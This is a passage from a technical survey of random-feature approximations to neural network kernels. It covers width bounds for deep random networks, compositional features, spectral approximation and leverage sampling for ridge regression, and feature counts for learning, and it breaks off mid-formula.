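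For two different inputs, a finite deep network also has a small bias, because its upper layers apply a curved function to noisy inner products from the layers below, and the average of a curved function differs from the function of the average. This bias is of order 1/D, much smaller than the random error, which is of order 1/√D. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025) averaged over five million random initialisations to measure such deviations in a four-layer ReLU network.

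### Computation skeletons

Daniely and colleagues proved width bounds for networks with almost any feed-forward wiring. They describe the wiring by a computation skeleton, a directed graph without cycles. Its input nodes hold parts of the input, each a unit vector, and every other node has an activation. Replacing each non-input node with r units gives a network, where r is the width of a fully connected layer or the number of channels in a convolutional one. The skeleton also defines a kernel, computed at each non-input node by applying the dual activation to the average of the incoming nodes' kernels. A chain of L nodes gives the fully connected kernel Σ_L.

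For a skeleton of depth L with s non-input nodes, the error at a given pair of inputs is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

r ≥ (4C⁴)^(L+1) log(8s/δ)/ε²

for smooth normalised activations whose values and slopes never exceed C in absolute value. For ReLU, it is enough that

r ≥ c L² log(8s/δ)/ε²,

where c is an unspecified constant and ε must be at most about 1/L.

The two bounds differ in how much an error can grow from one layer to the next. Each layer adds its own sampling error, and the next layer multiplies the errors it receives by at most some factor β. The total is at most one layer's sampling error times 1 + β + … + β^(L−1). For ReLU, β is close to 1 as long as the lengths stay close to 1, so the sum is close to L. For bounded activations, the proof uses β = 2C², and the sum grows exponentially with L.

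For normalised tanh, C is about 1.59, so each additional layer multiplies the required width by about 26. With three hidden layers, the bound requires 340 million units per layer to keep the error below 0.1 with 99% probability. This is a worst-case bound, and Daniely and colleagues conjectured that many other activations behave as well as ReLU. Even the quadratic bound for ReLU is pessimistic at t = 1, where the exact variance implies a width proportional to L. The proof adds the errors as if they all pointed in the same direction, but independent errors partly cancel.

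### What training the last layer can achieve

Accurate kernel values at individual pairs do not immediately imply that the network can represent the functions in the kernel space. Daniely and colleagues proved this separately, for any loss that changes by at most as much as the prediction does. If a ReLU network has width of order

R⁴L² log(·)/ε⁴,

then with high probability, every function of norm at most R in the kernel space has a counterpart in the network. The counterpart uses last-layer weights of length at most √2 R, and its expected loss is at most ε higher. The converse also holds. Every function that the network computes with last-layer weights of length at most R has a counterpart of norm at most √2 R in the kernel space. The logarithm contains the number of distinct examples that the data distribution can produce.

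The proof expresses a function in one space as a weighted sum of kernel functions k(xᵢ, ·), then uses the same weights with the other kernel. If the kernel values differ by at most η, the loss rises by at most 4R√η. Keeping this bound at ε requires η = (ε/4R)². The required width grows like 1/η², and therefore like R⁴/ε⁴. For R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the kernel error must be about 0.0006 or less. The usual Monte Carlo bound for independent bounded features grows only like R²/ε², but it covers approximation in only one direction between the two spaces, and the units of a deep network are not independent because they share the layers below.

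Because the theorem works in both directions, differences between kernels carry over to finite random networks. Daniely and colleagues compare a convolutional skeleton with a fully connected one on inputs of d coordinates, each +1 or −1. Functions of norm up to d^1.001 include complicated functions of neighbouring coordinates for the convolutional skeleton, but no products of three coordinates for the fully connected one. Either network needs a width of order d⁴/ε⁴, ignoring a small excess in the exponent of d and factors that grow more slowly than any fixed positive power of d. If d is large, no last-layer weights within the bound let the random fully connected network predict a product of three coordinates much better than a constant does. Barron's theorem, a classical result on approximation by one hidden layer, shows that fully connected networks can express a very wide range of functions,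 but it does not separate the two architectures in this way.

The result also explains part of the success of random initialisation. Before any training, the hidden layers provide features that can be combined to approximate every function of moderate norm in the kernel space, and finding the last-layer weights that do so is a convex problem. Gradient descent on all the weights may not find such a function, and changing the hidden layers might lead to a better one. Daniely and colleagues left open how much of the success of neural networks comes from initialisation. They cited experiments in which training only the last layer gave competitive accuracy on CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

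Daniely (2017), in *SGD Learns the Conjugate Kernel Class of the Network*, showed that training all layers does at least as well if the network is large enough and the steps are small and numerous enough. Stochastic gradient descent on all the weights then nearly matches the best kernel function of a given norm, for any input distribution. The required size and number of steps are polynomial for depths up to the logarithm of the input dimension. This method can therefore learn polynomials of constant degree with moderate coefficients in polynomial time.

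This guarantee is only a lower limit on what training achieves. Daniely gives the example of a network with one hidden layer of d ReLU units. The guarantee covers a class of functions so small that about d^(1/3) examples are enough to learn it, compared with about d² for the class of all functions the network can compute.

### Features sampled from a composition

A deep random network multiplies by a D-by-D matrix at every layer after the first. Daniely, Frostig and colleagues (2017), in *Random Features for Compositional Kernels*, avoid these matrices by sampling from the power series at each node of the skeleton. Their algorithm draws one feature as follows:

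1. Start at the output node and draw a degree k with probability a_k. With normalised activations, these coefficients add up to 1.
2. Choose k incoming nodes at random, possibly with repetitions, and draw a feature from each by the same procedure.
3. Multiply the k features. At an input node, return a basic random feature of that part of the input.

Averaging over the choice of node gives the average in the kernel's definition, and the mean of a product of independent features is the product of their kernels. Kar and Karnick also handled compositions, but they had to scale each feature because their degree probabilities did not match the coefficients. Here the scaling factor is 1. If the basic features have absolute value 1, so do all their products, and the error bound for Fourier features at a given pair of inputs applies unchanged at any depth.

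Such basic features exist for coordinates equal to +1 or −1, and for points on a circle. For a point on a circle, written as a complex number z, the feature is z or its conjugate with equal probability. Real numbers between −1 and 1 can first be mapped to a circle, although this changes the kernel as a function of the original input. For unit vectors in three or more dimensions, Daniely and colleagues proved that any feature scheme for x·x′ must have features with absolute values of at least √(d/2), up to an arbitrarily small margin. This is because the features must be linear in x, and their squared values at the d coordinate vectors add up to d on average. In high dimensions, a product of several such features can therefore be very large.

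For a skeleton with L layers that all use the same activation, each random feature is a product of κ′(1)ᴸ basic features on average. For ReLU, κ′(1) = 1, so the average is one at any depth, whereas computing a Fourier feature requires the whole input. These random features take little computation, but many of them are constant. In a fully connected ReLU kernel, the constant share is the kernel's value at t = 0, which is 32% for one layer, 49% for two and 60% for three. Merging duplicates makes room for more informative features. With this change, the method approximated both a Gaussian kernel and a three-layer convolutional kernel on CIFAR-10 images more accurately than baselines that used Fourier features.

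Daniely and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on one million such features and compared them with networks built from the same skeletons, in which they trained all the weights. These networks had 64 channels per convolutional layer and 384 units per fully connected layer.

| Skeleton | Random features | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Nine convolutional skeletons | 69.6–72.9% | 73.6–77.1% |
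| Fully connected | 60.0% | 55.1% |

The trained convolutional network was more accurate than the random features in every pair, by 3.3 to 5.3 percentage points. Switching from the fully connected skeleton to a convolutional one raised the accuracy of the random features by 10 to 13 points, so on this task the choice of skeleton mattered more than the choice between random features and trained networks. The same two skeletons were the most accurate with both methods, and the random features required solving only convex problems.

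### From a kernel to an activation

One random layer with Hermite coefficients b_k = ±√a_k reproduces any dot-product kernel valid in all dimensions, including the kernel of a deep network. Daniely and colleagues pointed out in their work on skeletons that one layer with dual activation κ₂(κ₁(t)) can replace two consecutive fully connected layers with dual activations κ₁ and κ₂.

Liang and Tran-Bach (2020), in *Mehler's Formula, Branching Process, and Compositional Kernels of Deep Neural Networks*, turned this observation into an algorithm. (Mehler's formula expresses the joint density of two correlated Gaussians through Hermite polynomials.) To compress L layers into one:

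1. Compute the power-series coefficients a_k of the L-layer kernel.
2. Define the activation σ_L(z) = Σ √a_k H_k(z).
3. Draw D standard Gaussian vectors ωⱼ and use the features σ_L(ωⱼ·x)/√D.

Suppose that each individual in a population has k children with probability a_k, the coefficient of tᵏ in the single-layer kernel. Then the coefficient of tᵏ in the L-layer kernel is the probability that one ancestor has exactly k descendants in generation L. The recursive algorithm above simulates this process, and the individuals in the last generation are the basic features.

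For two ReLU layers, the coefficients begin 0.494, 0.302 and 0.138, so the activation begins with 0.703 + 0.549z + 0.371(z² − 1)/√2. With d = 1,000 and D = 10,000, two random layers need about 110 million multiplications per input, while the compressed layer needs about 10 million, plus those used to evaluate the activation.

Liang and Tran-Bach give a second algorithm that also covers kernels valid only up to some dimension, such as P₂. Its features are the same as the random Gegenbauer features that Han and colleagues published later.

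In practice, the Hermite series has to stop at some degree m. For n random points on a sphere in high dimension d, the inner product t of two distinct points is of order 1/√d, so high powers of t matter only on the diagonal of the Gram matrix, where t = 1. Liang and Tran-Bach proved that if d grows slightly faster than n^(2/(m+1)), the terms above degree m only add a constant to the diagonal, as a ridge penalty does. They therefore suggest replacing these terms with independent Gaussian noise in each feature.

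Liang and Tran-Bach tested compressed networks with 2,048 features and terms up to degree 20, after centring the original activations. On MNIST, test accuracy was 95–97% for all four activations at depths 1 to 3. On CIFAR10, accuracy with features from ReLU networks fell from 47% at depth 1 to 39% at depth 4 and 30% at depth 8, while accuracy with features from sigmoid networks stayed at 43–44%. They suspect that sigmoid accuracy holds steady with depth because the sigmoid's low-degree coefficients shrink more slowly.

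### Units and products for the same kernel

The signs of the b_k do not affect the kernel, but they strongly affect the variance. For exp(t − 1), positive signs give the activation exp(z − 1), whose variance at t = 1 is e⁴ − 1 ≈ 53.6 per unit. The sign pattern +, +, −, −, repeated, gives cos z + sin z instead. This has the same dual, because

E[(cos U + sin U)(cos V + sin V)] = E[cos(U − V)] + E[sin(U + V)] = exp(t − 1),

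but its variance is only 0.5. Fourier features for the Gaussian kernel on the sphere are therefore random units with well-chosen signs.

For the ReLU kernel, positive signs are much worse. Products of Hermite polynomials never have a negative mean, so E[σ(U)⁴] is at least Σ a_k²E[H_k(U)⁴]. For even k, a_k² falls only like k⁻⁵ while E[H_k(U)⁴] grows like 9ᵏ/k, so the variance is infinite. Cutting the series at degree 20 makes the variance finite, but it is still above a billion. Part of the kernel value at t = 1 then comes from values of ω·x that almost never occur, so an estimate from a few thousand units is usually too low. ReLU itself has the same kernel with a variance of 5, because its mixed signs make the large terms cancel.

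Kar and Karnick's power-series features can be compared directly with these units. The table gives D times the variance at t = 1, with Gaussian projections and the best division of the features among the degrees.

| Kernel | Features | D × variance | Bias at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(t − 1) | units exp(z − 1) | 53.6 | none |
| exp(t − 1) | units cos z + sin z | 0.5 | none |
| exp(t − 1) | products of all degrees | 2.4 | none |
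| ReLU, κ₁ | ReLU units | 5 | none |
| ReLU, κ₁ | products up to degree 4 | 1.6 | 0.009 |
| ReLU, κ₁ | products of all degrees | infinite | none |

With 10,000 features, products up to degree 4 have a root-mean-square error of 0.016, including bias, compared with 0.022 for ReLU units. Raising the maximum degree reduces the bias but increases the variance. Beyond roughly 300,000 features, ReLU units are more accurate than products with even the best maximum degree. ReLU units also need only one projection per feature, compared with an average of 1.6 for products up to degree 4, and make no error for opposite inputs. Products are the better choice when the number of features is moderate and low degrees dominate the kernel.

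### Independent blocks of random layers

Takhanov (2024), in *Multi-layer random features and the approximation power of neural networks*, avoids the dependence between units of a deep random network by changing the architecture. He draws T separate random networks, each with its own hidden layers of widths n₁, …, n_{L−1} and a single unit in layer L, and fits only the T weights that combine these units, by least squares. The T features are independent, so the Monte Carlo bound applies to their average kernel. The remaining error is the bias of this kernel relative to the infinite-width one.

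For a function f in the space of the NNGP kernel, suitable random blocks and weights achieve a root-mean-square error of at most

‖f‖ · [S/√T + cC₁ √(Σ_{j<L} (L − j) C₂^(2(L−j))/n_j)],

where S is the largest absolute value of the activation, c is a universal constant, and C₁ and C₂ depend on the activation and its first four derivatives. With one hidden layer the second term vanishes, and the activation only has to be bounded. Deeper networks also need bounded derivatives up to the fourth, which excludes ReLU. Since C₂ is at least 5/2, the required widths grow exponentially with depth, as they do in Daniely and colleagues' bound for smooth activations.

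At fixed depth, T and the widths must both be of order ‖f‖²/ε². With two or more hidden layers there are T blocks of that width, so the total number of units is again of order ‖f‖⁴/ε⁴.

For one hidden layer, Takhanov also compared the theorem with Barron's. Barron's error bound has the form C_f/√T, where the Barron norm C_f measures how much high-frequency content f has. On the sphere, if the kernel's eigenvalues μ_k decay more slowly than about k^(−d−2/3), some functions have a small norm in the kernel space but an arbitrarily large Barron norm. For these functions, random features guarantee a smaller network than Barron's theorem does. If the eigenvalues decay clearly faster, the Barron norm is at most a constant times the kernel norm.

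Takhanov assigns both step units and ReLU to the slow group, with a decay of k^(−d). This is right for step units, but for ReLU it is the rate of the NTK. By Bietti and Bach's rule, the eigenvalues of a ReLU layer's NNGP kernel decay like k^(−d−2), which puts ReLU in the fast group. Takhanov's measurements in three dimensions support the faster rate. On a log-log plot against rank, the eigenvalues fell with a slope of 2.7 to 2.9, while k^(−d) would give 1.5 and k^(−d−2) would give 2.5. He attributed the discrepancy to having too few accurate eigenvalues.

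His learning experiments used random combinations of spherical harmonics of a single degree k as targets. The targets' norms grow rapidly with k, both in the kernel space and in Barron's sense, so neither theorem guarantees a small network. With frozen hidden weights, the results agreed with the kernel theory. Activations with slowly decaying eigenvalues, such as ReLU, had smaller errors than the cosine and the Gaussian bump exp(−z²/2), whose eigenvalues decay exponentially or faster.

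When Takhanov trained both layers of networks with 256 or 1,024 hidden units, the order reversed. In three dimensions, networks with the Gaussian bump did better than predicting zero at every degree from 1 to 21. Networks with the cosine failed to do so from degree 14 on, and ReLU networks from degree 10 on. Ranking the activations by the NTK's eigenvalues also gives the opposite order to this one, so neither kernel at initialisation accounts for what these networks learned.

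## What an approximation must preserve for learning

A learning method uses the kernel values of all pairs of inputs at once, so error bounds for single pairs do not settle how well it will work with an approximate kernel k̂(x, x′) = z(x)·z(x′). Errors that look negligible one by one can add up, and large ones can be harmless. "A good approximation" can mean at least five things:

| Sense | Requirement |
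|---|---|
| Small error at each pair | k̂(x, x′) differs from k(x, x′) by at most η |
| Small relative error | the difference is at most η times k(x, x′) |
| Spectral approximation | vᵀ(K̂ + λI)v is within a factor 1 ± ε of vᵀ(K + λI)v for every vector v |
| Approximation of the function space | every f of norm 1 in the kernel space has a close counterpart w·z(x) with w of moderate length |
| Small loss of test accuracy | predictions at new inputs are almost as good as with the exact kernel |

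Here K̂ is the Gram matrix of k̂ on the training inputs.

### From single pairs to whole directions

Suppose that n = 10,000 and every entry of K̂ is within 0.01 of the corresponding entry of K. In the worst case, K̂ − K = 0.01ssᵀ, where s is a vector whose entries are all +1 or −1. If s is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue 1, the error raises that eigenvalue by 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, to 101. With λ = 10, ridge regression using K reproduces 1/11, or 9%, of the labels' component along s, while ridge regression using K̂ reproduces 101/111, or 91%. If that component is noise, the approximate version fits most of it.

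An entrywise bound η therefore guarantees spectral approximation only if nη ≤ ελ. For λ = 10 and ε = 0.1, this means η ≤ 0.0001, which takes on the order of 100 million features. Smaller ridges require an even smaller η, and Avron, Musco and colleagues (2018) note in *Random Fourier Features for Kernel Ridge Regression* that λ is sometimes very small in practice. Random errors seldom combine to reach the worst case of nη, but a bound on single entries cannot rule it out.

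A spectral approximation can also have large errors in individual entries. With λ = 100 and ε = 0.1, it may add 10 to one diagonal entry of K, even if no kernel value exceeds 1. This change raises the ridge from 100 to 110 for only one training point.

If every entry of K has a relative error of at most η, the error in any direction is at most η times the largest sum of absolute values in a row of K. This is a strong guarantee if most pairs have kernel values near zero, but random features estimate those values worst in relative terms. For the kernel t¹⁰ at t = 0.5, 10,000 products of Gaussian projections gave a typical error of 0.076 on a value of 0.001. Ridge regression does not need small relative errors on such pairs.

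Good test accuracy does not imply any of the other properties. If the labels are a linear function of the input plus noise, a map that keeps only the linear term of exp(t − 1) can predict better than the full kernel because it has fewer ways to fit the noise, even though its kernel value for identical inputs is 0.37 instead of 1.

### Why spectral approximation keeps ridge regression close

Write M = K + λI and M̂ = K̂ + λI. The exact predictions at the training inputs are KM⁻¹y = y − λM⁻¹y, and the minimum of the ridge objective is J = λyᵀM⁻¹y. Replacing K with K̂ changes the predictions by

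λ(M⁻¹ − M̂⁻¹)y.

To bound this, write M̂ = M^(1/2)(I + A)M^(1/2). Spectral approximation means exactly that the eigenvalues of A lie between −ε and ε. The change in the predictions becomes

λM^(−1/2)[I − (I + A)⁻¹]M^(−1/2)y.

The vector M^(−1/2)y has squared length J/λ. The bracket multiplies its length by at most ε/(1 − ε), and the remaining factor M^(−1/2) by at most 1/√λ. The sum of the squared changes is therefore at most

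(ε/(1 − ε))² J.

For ε = 0.1, the bound is 1.2% of J, and J is at most the sum of the squared labels. The bound holds for any labels and depends on the number of examples only through J.

Even a rough spectral approximation can help compute the exact solution. Avron and colleagues use M̂ as a preconditioner, an easily inverted stand-in for M that speeds up an iterative solver. The number of iterations is proportional to √((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)), which is only about 1.7 for ε = 1/2. For a fixed accuracy, the solution takes on the order of nD² + n² operations instead of n³.

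### Statistical dimension and rank

Ridge regression reproduces a fraction μ/(μ + λ) of the labels' component along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue μ. The statistical dimension adds up these fractions:

s_λ = Σ μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ) = trace of K(K + λI)⁻¹.

Each direction with μᵢ far above λ adds almost 1 to the statistical dimension s_λ, and each with μᵢ far below λ adds almost 0. If k(x, x) = 1, the eigenvalues add up to n, so s_λ is at most n/λ, and it is often much smaller. For example, with the kernel exp(t − 1), a million uniformly random points on the sphere in ten dimensions, and λ = 1,000, the bound n/λ is 1,000. Approximating the eigenvalues of K by n times the eigenvalues μ_k of the harmonics gives s_λ of about 101, of which degrees 2 and 3 contribute 80. Reducing λ to 100 raises s_λ to about 306.

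A map with D features has a Gram matrix K̂ of rank at most D, so it needs at least n features to fit arbitrary labels on n examples exactly. Even without a ridge penalty, least squares with 1,000 features accounts for only 10% of the sum of squares of 10,000 random ±1 labels on average. An exact kernel with an invertible Gram matrix accounts for all of it.

With a ridge λ, K̂ can be zero in directions where K is small. If K̂ maps a unit vector v to zero, spectral approximation requires vᵀKv ≤ ελ/(1 − ε). With D features, the vectors that K̂ maps to zero form a space of dimension at least n − D, and any such space contains a unit vector for which vᵀKv is at least the (D + 1)-th eigenvalue of K. For ε = 1/2 the bound is λ, so every feature map needs at least as many features as K has eigenvalues above λ. In the example with λ = 1,000, K has 65 such eigenvalues, which belong to the harmonics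 up to degree 2.

Statistical dimension also measures how much noise the regression fits. Let the labels be the values f of an unknown function at the training inputs plus independent noise of variance σ_y². Avron and colleagues start from an upper bound on the expected mean squared error of exact ridge regression at these inputs,

B = (λfᵀM⁻¹f + σ_y²s_λ)/n,

and prove that with K̂ the error is at most

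B/(1 − ε) + (ε/(1 + ε)) · (D/n) · σ_y².

The last term can dominate when D is much larger than s_λ. For unbiased features, this term is pessimistic because the statistical dimension of K̂ is on average no larger than that of K. This follows because μ/(μ + λ) is concave in μ.

### Sampling features by leverage

Some random features matter more than others for spectral approximation. For a parameter ω, let c(ω) be the list of the n values ψ(ω, xᵢ). Its ridge leverage score is

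ℓ(ω) = c(ω)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹c(ω).

The score is high if the feature points in a direction that few other features cover. Since c(ω)c(ω)ᵀ has mean K, the mean score is the trace of (K + λI)⁻¹K, which is the statistical dimension.

The matrix M^(−1/2)K̂M^(−1/2) is an average of D independent matrices of rank one, and the only nonzero eigenvalue of each is the feature's score. Concentration inequalities for random matrices show that such an average is accurate once D is large compared with the highest score, divided by ε². For Fourier features the highest score is at most n/λ. Avron and colleagues prove that

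D ≥ (8/(3ε²)) · (n/λ) · log(16s_λ/δ)

frequencies give a spectral approximation with probability at least 1 − δ.

Leverage-score sampling instead draws ω with density proportional to its original density times ℓ(ω), and multiplies the feature by √(s_λ/ℓ(ω)) to keep the kernel estimate unbiased. Every rescaled feature then has the same score, s_λ, which replaces n/λ in the bound. In the example with a million points and λ = 1,000, setting ε = 1/2 and δ = 0.01 requires 128,000 frequencies with plain sampling and 13,000 with leverage-score sampling.

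Avron and colleagues constructed grids of points, even in one dimension, on which the Gaussian kernel needs on the order of n/λ plain Fourier features although the statistical dimension is much smaller, so the gap is not only a weakness of the proof. The score is high over a range of frequencies, and the Gaussian density is so low at the edge of this range that plain sampling misses some of those frequencies. The region covered by their grids grows slowly with n, and they conjecture that the same result holds on a fixed region.

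*Generalized Leverage Score Sampling for Neural Networks* (Lee, Shen and colleagues, 2020) extended the upper bound to any kernel that is an average of products of features, which includes the kernels of random layers. But computing the scores exactly requires inverting K + λI, which random features are supposed to avoid. *On the Equivalence between Kernel Quadrature Rules and Random Feature Expansions* (Bach, 2015) suggests drawing a large pool of N features, estimating the scores within the pool, and resampling from it, which takes order N³ operations. According to Liu and colleagues, sampling from a surrogate for the scores takes only order nD² operations, the same order as ridge regression with plain features.

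For dot-product kernels, symmetry sometimes makes the correction unnecessary. If the inputs are uniform on the sphere and the features are σ(w·x) with w uniform on the sphere, rotating w is equivalent to rotating the data. When n is large, all the scores are then nearly equal, so plain sampling is nearly the same as leverage sampling. Bach observes the same for the features he uses in numerical integration. Real data are rarely so symmetric, and weights that point towards regions with little data can have much higher scores than the rest.

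### Predictions at new inputs

Spectral approximation of K concerns only the training inputs, where it implies approximation of the function space. If f has norm at most 1, the vector u of its values at these inputs satisfies uᵀM⁻¹u ≤ 1, so uᵀM̂⁻¹u ≤ 1/(1 − ε). Fitting u by ridge regression on the random features therefore gives an objective of at most λ/(1 − ε). For ε = 1/2, the fitted function has norm at most √2 and a mean squared distance from f of at most 2λ/n. The converse fails because, after one large spurious feature is added to the map, the features can still approximate every such f this well, but the upper bound in the spectral condition is violated.

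Bach proved a version for new inputs from the same distribution. He replaces s_λ with its counterpart for the whole distribution,

s = Σ μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ/n),

where the μᵢ are now the eigenvalues of the kernel under that distribution. With D ≥ 5s log(16s/δ) features drawn by leverage, every function of norm 1 has a counterpart of norm at most 2 with a mean squared error of at most 4λ/n. In the running example, about 6,100 features bring the root-mean-square error below 0.063 for all such functions at once, with 99% probability. Bach also proved a lower bound for any choice of features, random or not, under the same limits on their sizes and weights. It has the order of the number of eigenvalues above 144λ/n, divided by a logarithm. If the eigenvalues decay regularly, the two bounds agree up to constants and logarithms.

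This approximation goes in only one direction, from the kernel space to the random features, whereas Daniely and colleagues' theorem for deep networks covers both. One direction is enough for learning if the features are not too large. For losses such as those of logistic regression and support vector machines, Bach showed that about n^(1/(2a)) log n features, sampled according to leverage, preserve the usual 1/√n guarantee when the eigenvalues decay like i^(−2a). If the eigenvalues decay only slightly faster than 1/i, his bound requires on the order of n log n features, which is no saving over the exact kernel method.

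### About √n features for ridge regression

Rudi and Rosasco (2018), in *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features*, proved a much better worst-case result for the squared loss. They make four assumptions:

- The training examples are independent draws from one distribution, and the labels are bounded.
- The kernel is an average of products ψ(ω, x)ψ(ω, x′), where ψ is continuous and its absolute value never exceeds a constant κ.
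- Some function f* in the kernel space attains the lowest expected squared error possible in that space.
- The ridge is λ = √n, or n^(−1/2) in their convention, which averages the squared errors.

For large enough n, the theorem then says that

D = c₀√n log(108κ²√n/δ)

features drawn by plain sampling give an expected squared error at most c₁ log²(18/δ)/√n above that of f*, with probability at least 1 − δ. The constants c₀ and c₁ do not depend on n or δ. Exact kernel ridge regression has the same 1/√n rate, and no method can improve on it in the worst case under these assumptions. Earlier results by Rahimi and Recht needed a number of features proportional to n.

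For a million examples, √n log n is about 14,000 features, ignoring constants. Fitting that many features takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations and 110 GB of memory, compared with 10¹⁸ operations and 8 TB for the exact Gram matrix. The number of features agrees in order of magnitude with the spectral bound for Fourier features, because n/λ = √n when λ = √n.

The assumptions exclude ReLU units with Gaussian weights, which are unbounded, but weights of unit length give the same kernel with κ = √(2d). They also require f* to exist, which is a real restriction. For example, if the labels are the sign of x₁ and the kernel is exp(t − 1), functions in the kernel space can come arbitrarily close to the labels, but none attains the minimum because they are all continuous.

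Easier problems allow faster rates, and these may require more features or fewer. Rudi and Rosasco describe a problem by two numbers. The eigenvalues decay like i^(−1/γ), with γ between 0 and 1, so a small γ means a small kernel space. The smoothness r of the target is at least 1/2 and says that Σ cᵢ²/μᵢ^(2r) is finite, where cᵢ is the target's coefficient along the i-th eigenfunction. Every function in the kernel space has r = 1/2. For r up to 1, the best rate is n^(−2r/(2r+γ)), and plain sampling reaches it with about

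n^((1+γ(2r−1))/(2r+γ))

features, up to a logarithm. With leverage sampling the exponent falls to (γ + 2r − 1)/(2r + γ). The numbers in brackets are for a million examples, without constants and logarithms.

| r | γ | Excess error | Plain features | Leverage-sampled features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | n^(−1/2) | n^(1/2) (1,000) | n^(1/2) (1,000) |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | n^(−2/3) | n^(2/3) (10,000) | n^(1/3) (100) |
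| 1/2 | 0 | n^(−1) | n (1,000,000) | constant |
| 1 | 1/2 | n^(−4/5) | n^(3/5) (4,000) | n^(3/5) (4,000) |
| 1 | 0 | n^(−1) | n^(1/2) (1,000) | n^(1/2) (1,000) |

For r = 1/2, the number of features at the best ridge λ is n/λ with plain sampling and the statistical dimension s_λ with leverage sampling. Leverage sampling helps most when the kernel space is small, because the best ridge can then be small, which raises n/λ but barely changes s_λ. For r = 1, leverage sampling does not reduce the number of features.

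Rudi and Rosasco had no lower bound on the number of features, so they tested the leverage exponents numerically with spline kernels on an interval. For 1,000 to 10,000 examples, they measured how many features were needed to bring the error within 5% of the exact kernel's, and the counts were within one standard deviation of the prediction.

Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, later derived a formula for the test error itself. Under power-law assumptions, the formula shows that the number of features must grow at least as fast as n^((γ + 2r − 1)/(2r + γ)) to reach the best rate when r is between 1/2 and 1. This is the same exponent as for leverage sampling. The formula also shows that having few features acts as a ridge. If D < n and the explicit ridge tends to zero, the effective ridge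 is the one at which the statistical dimension equals D. Their proof assumes that the eigenfunctions behave somewhat like independent variables, but they expect that this assumption can be relaxed for data on the sphere.

The Nyström method is an alternative to random features that uses kernel values at randomly chosen training points as features. Rudi and Rosasco find essentially no difference between the two methods in the worst case, but Nyström needs fewer features on easier problems because the training points already reflect the data distribution.

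### Variance away from the data

A Gaussian process gives a variance with each prediction. With the Gaussian kernel, this variance should return to its prior value, 1, far from the training inputs. An approximation can get the variance wrong there and still have a low average prediction error, because inputs that the data distribution almost never produces barely affect the average.

An approximation can fail because it truncates a power series, which makes the variance collapse far from the origin, even when predictions near the origin are good. In a one-dimensional regression in *Improved Random Features for Dot Product Kernels*, ten features from a truncated series predicted more accurately near the origin than ten Fourier features did. Adding k(x, x) minus the mean of k̂(x, x) to the variance corrects the collapse.

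For unbiased features this correction is zero, yet they can fail as well. D features turn the Gaussian process into a linear model with D unknown weights. If the noise has variance λ, the predictive variance is

λz(x)ᵀ(ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹z(x).

For Fourier features, z(x) has length 1 for every x. If the data determine all the weights equally well, ZᵀZ = (n/D)I, and the variance is λ/(λ + n/D) at every x, however far from the data. For n = 10,000, D = 100 and λ = 0.01, the variance is 0.0001 instead of 1, because the linear model has only 100 weights and the data determine them almost completely.

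Spectral approximation would prevent this collapse, but only if the Gram matrix included x. The predictive variance at x plus λ is the reciprocal of x's diagonal entry in M⁻¹, where M is the enlarged matrix, so a spectral approximation of M preserves this sum within a factor of 1 ± ε. In the example, the sum falls by a factor of 100, from 1.01 to 0.0101.

### Positivity and attention

K̂ never has a negative eigenvalue, but it can have negative entries even if all the exact kernel values are positive. In ridge regression such entries are ordinary errors, but they matter more in Transformer attention. Attention averages vectors with weights proportional to exp(q·kⱼ), where q is a query vector and the kⱼ are key vectors. Dividing by the sum of the exponentials makes the weights add up to 1. If some of the estimated exponentials are negative, the estimated sum can be close to zero, and the average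 can become arbitrarily large.

For two opposite vectors q and kⱼ of length 2, the exact value is exp(−4) ≈ 0.018. Fourier features estimate a Gaussian kernel, and this estimate is then multiplied by exp(‖q‖²/2 + ‖kⱼ‖²/2), which is about 55 here. With 10,000 frequencies, the standard error after this multiplication is 0.39, so the estimate is negative in nearly half of all draws.

The features exp(ω·x − ‖x‖²/2), with standard Gaussian ω, are always positive, and they give a kernel estimate with the same mean as Fourier features do. The estimate is exact for opposite vectors of equal length. But for two identical vectors of length 2, where Fourier features are exact, the standard error with 10,000 positive features is about 30 times the true kernel value.

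Attention requires kernel estimates with small relative error. If every estimate is within a factor of 1 ± η of the true value, with η < 1, then all the estimates are positive and each attention weight changes by a factor of at most (1 + η)/(1 − η), which is about 1.22 for η = 0.1.

### Learning the activation and choosing the number of features

The results so far assume a kernel fixed in advance. *On the Generalization Properties of Learning the Random Feature Models* (Ma, Yang and Yang, 2025) relaxes this assumption by learning the activation, and therefore the kernel. The hidden weights stay frozen, and all units share an adjustable combination of Gaussian bumps as their activation, which is fitted together with the output weights.

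This flexibility hardly changes the number of features needed. For the squared loss and an excess error of ε, the bound for plain sampling is of order 1/ε, up to logarithms, whereas the bound in earlier work on the same model was of order 1/ε². With leverage sampling and eigenvalues that decay like i^(−a), the bound falls to (1/ε)^(1/a). For ε = 0.01 and a = 2, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives 100 features for plain sampling, 10,000 for the earlier bound and 10 for leverage sampling. The theory covers targets whose activation vanishes outside a bounded interval. Since the leverage scores depend on an activation that is still unknown, the algorithm first finds an approximate kernel and then draws the features for the final model. In simulations, the leverage-sampled models matched the plain ones with significantly fewer features.

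Another practical difficulty is that the best ridge and the number of features depend on r and γ, which are unknown. Nguyen and Mücke (2026), in *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks*, choose both from the training data, with early stopping in place of the ridge. After τ steps, gradient descent with a constant step size has mostly fitted the directions where K/n has eigenvalues above about 1/τ, so stopping at τ resembles using a ridge of n/τ.

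The classical discrepancy principle stops when the mean squared residual falls to the noise variance σ_y². But that residual fluctuates by about σ_y²/√n, which is too large to achieve rates faster than 1/√n. Earlier work therefore smoothed the residual by damping the directions with eigenvalues below 1/T. It then compared the result with the noise expected in the remaining directions, which is σ_y² times their statistical dimension divided by n. This rule stops too early if T is chosen badly. Nguyen and Mücke require the stopping condition to hold for every T in the sequence τ, eτ, e²τ and so on up to n.

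To choose the number of features, their algorithm tries D = 2, 7, 20, 54 and further powers of e, rounded down. It accepts the first D for which the stopping time is below D and

D ≥ c n log n / s,

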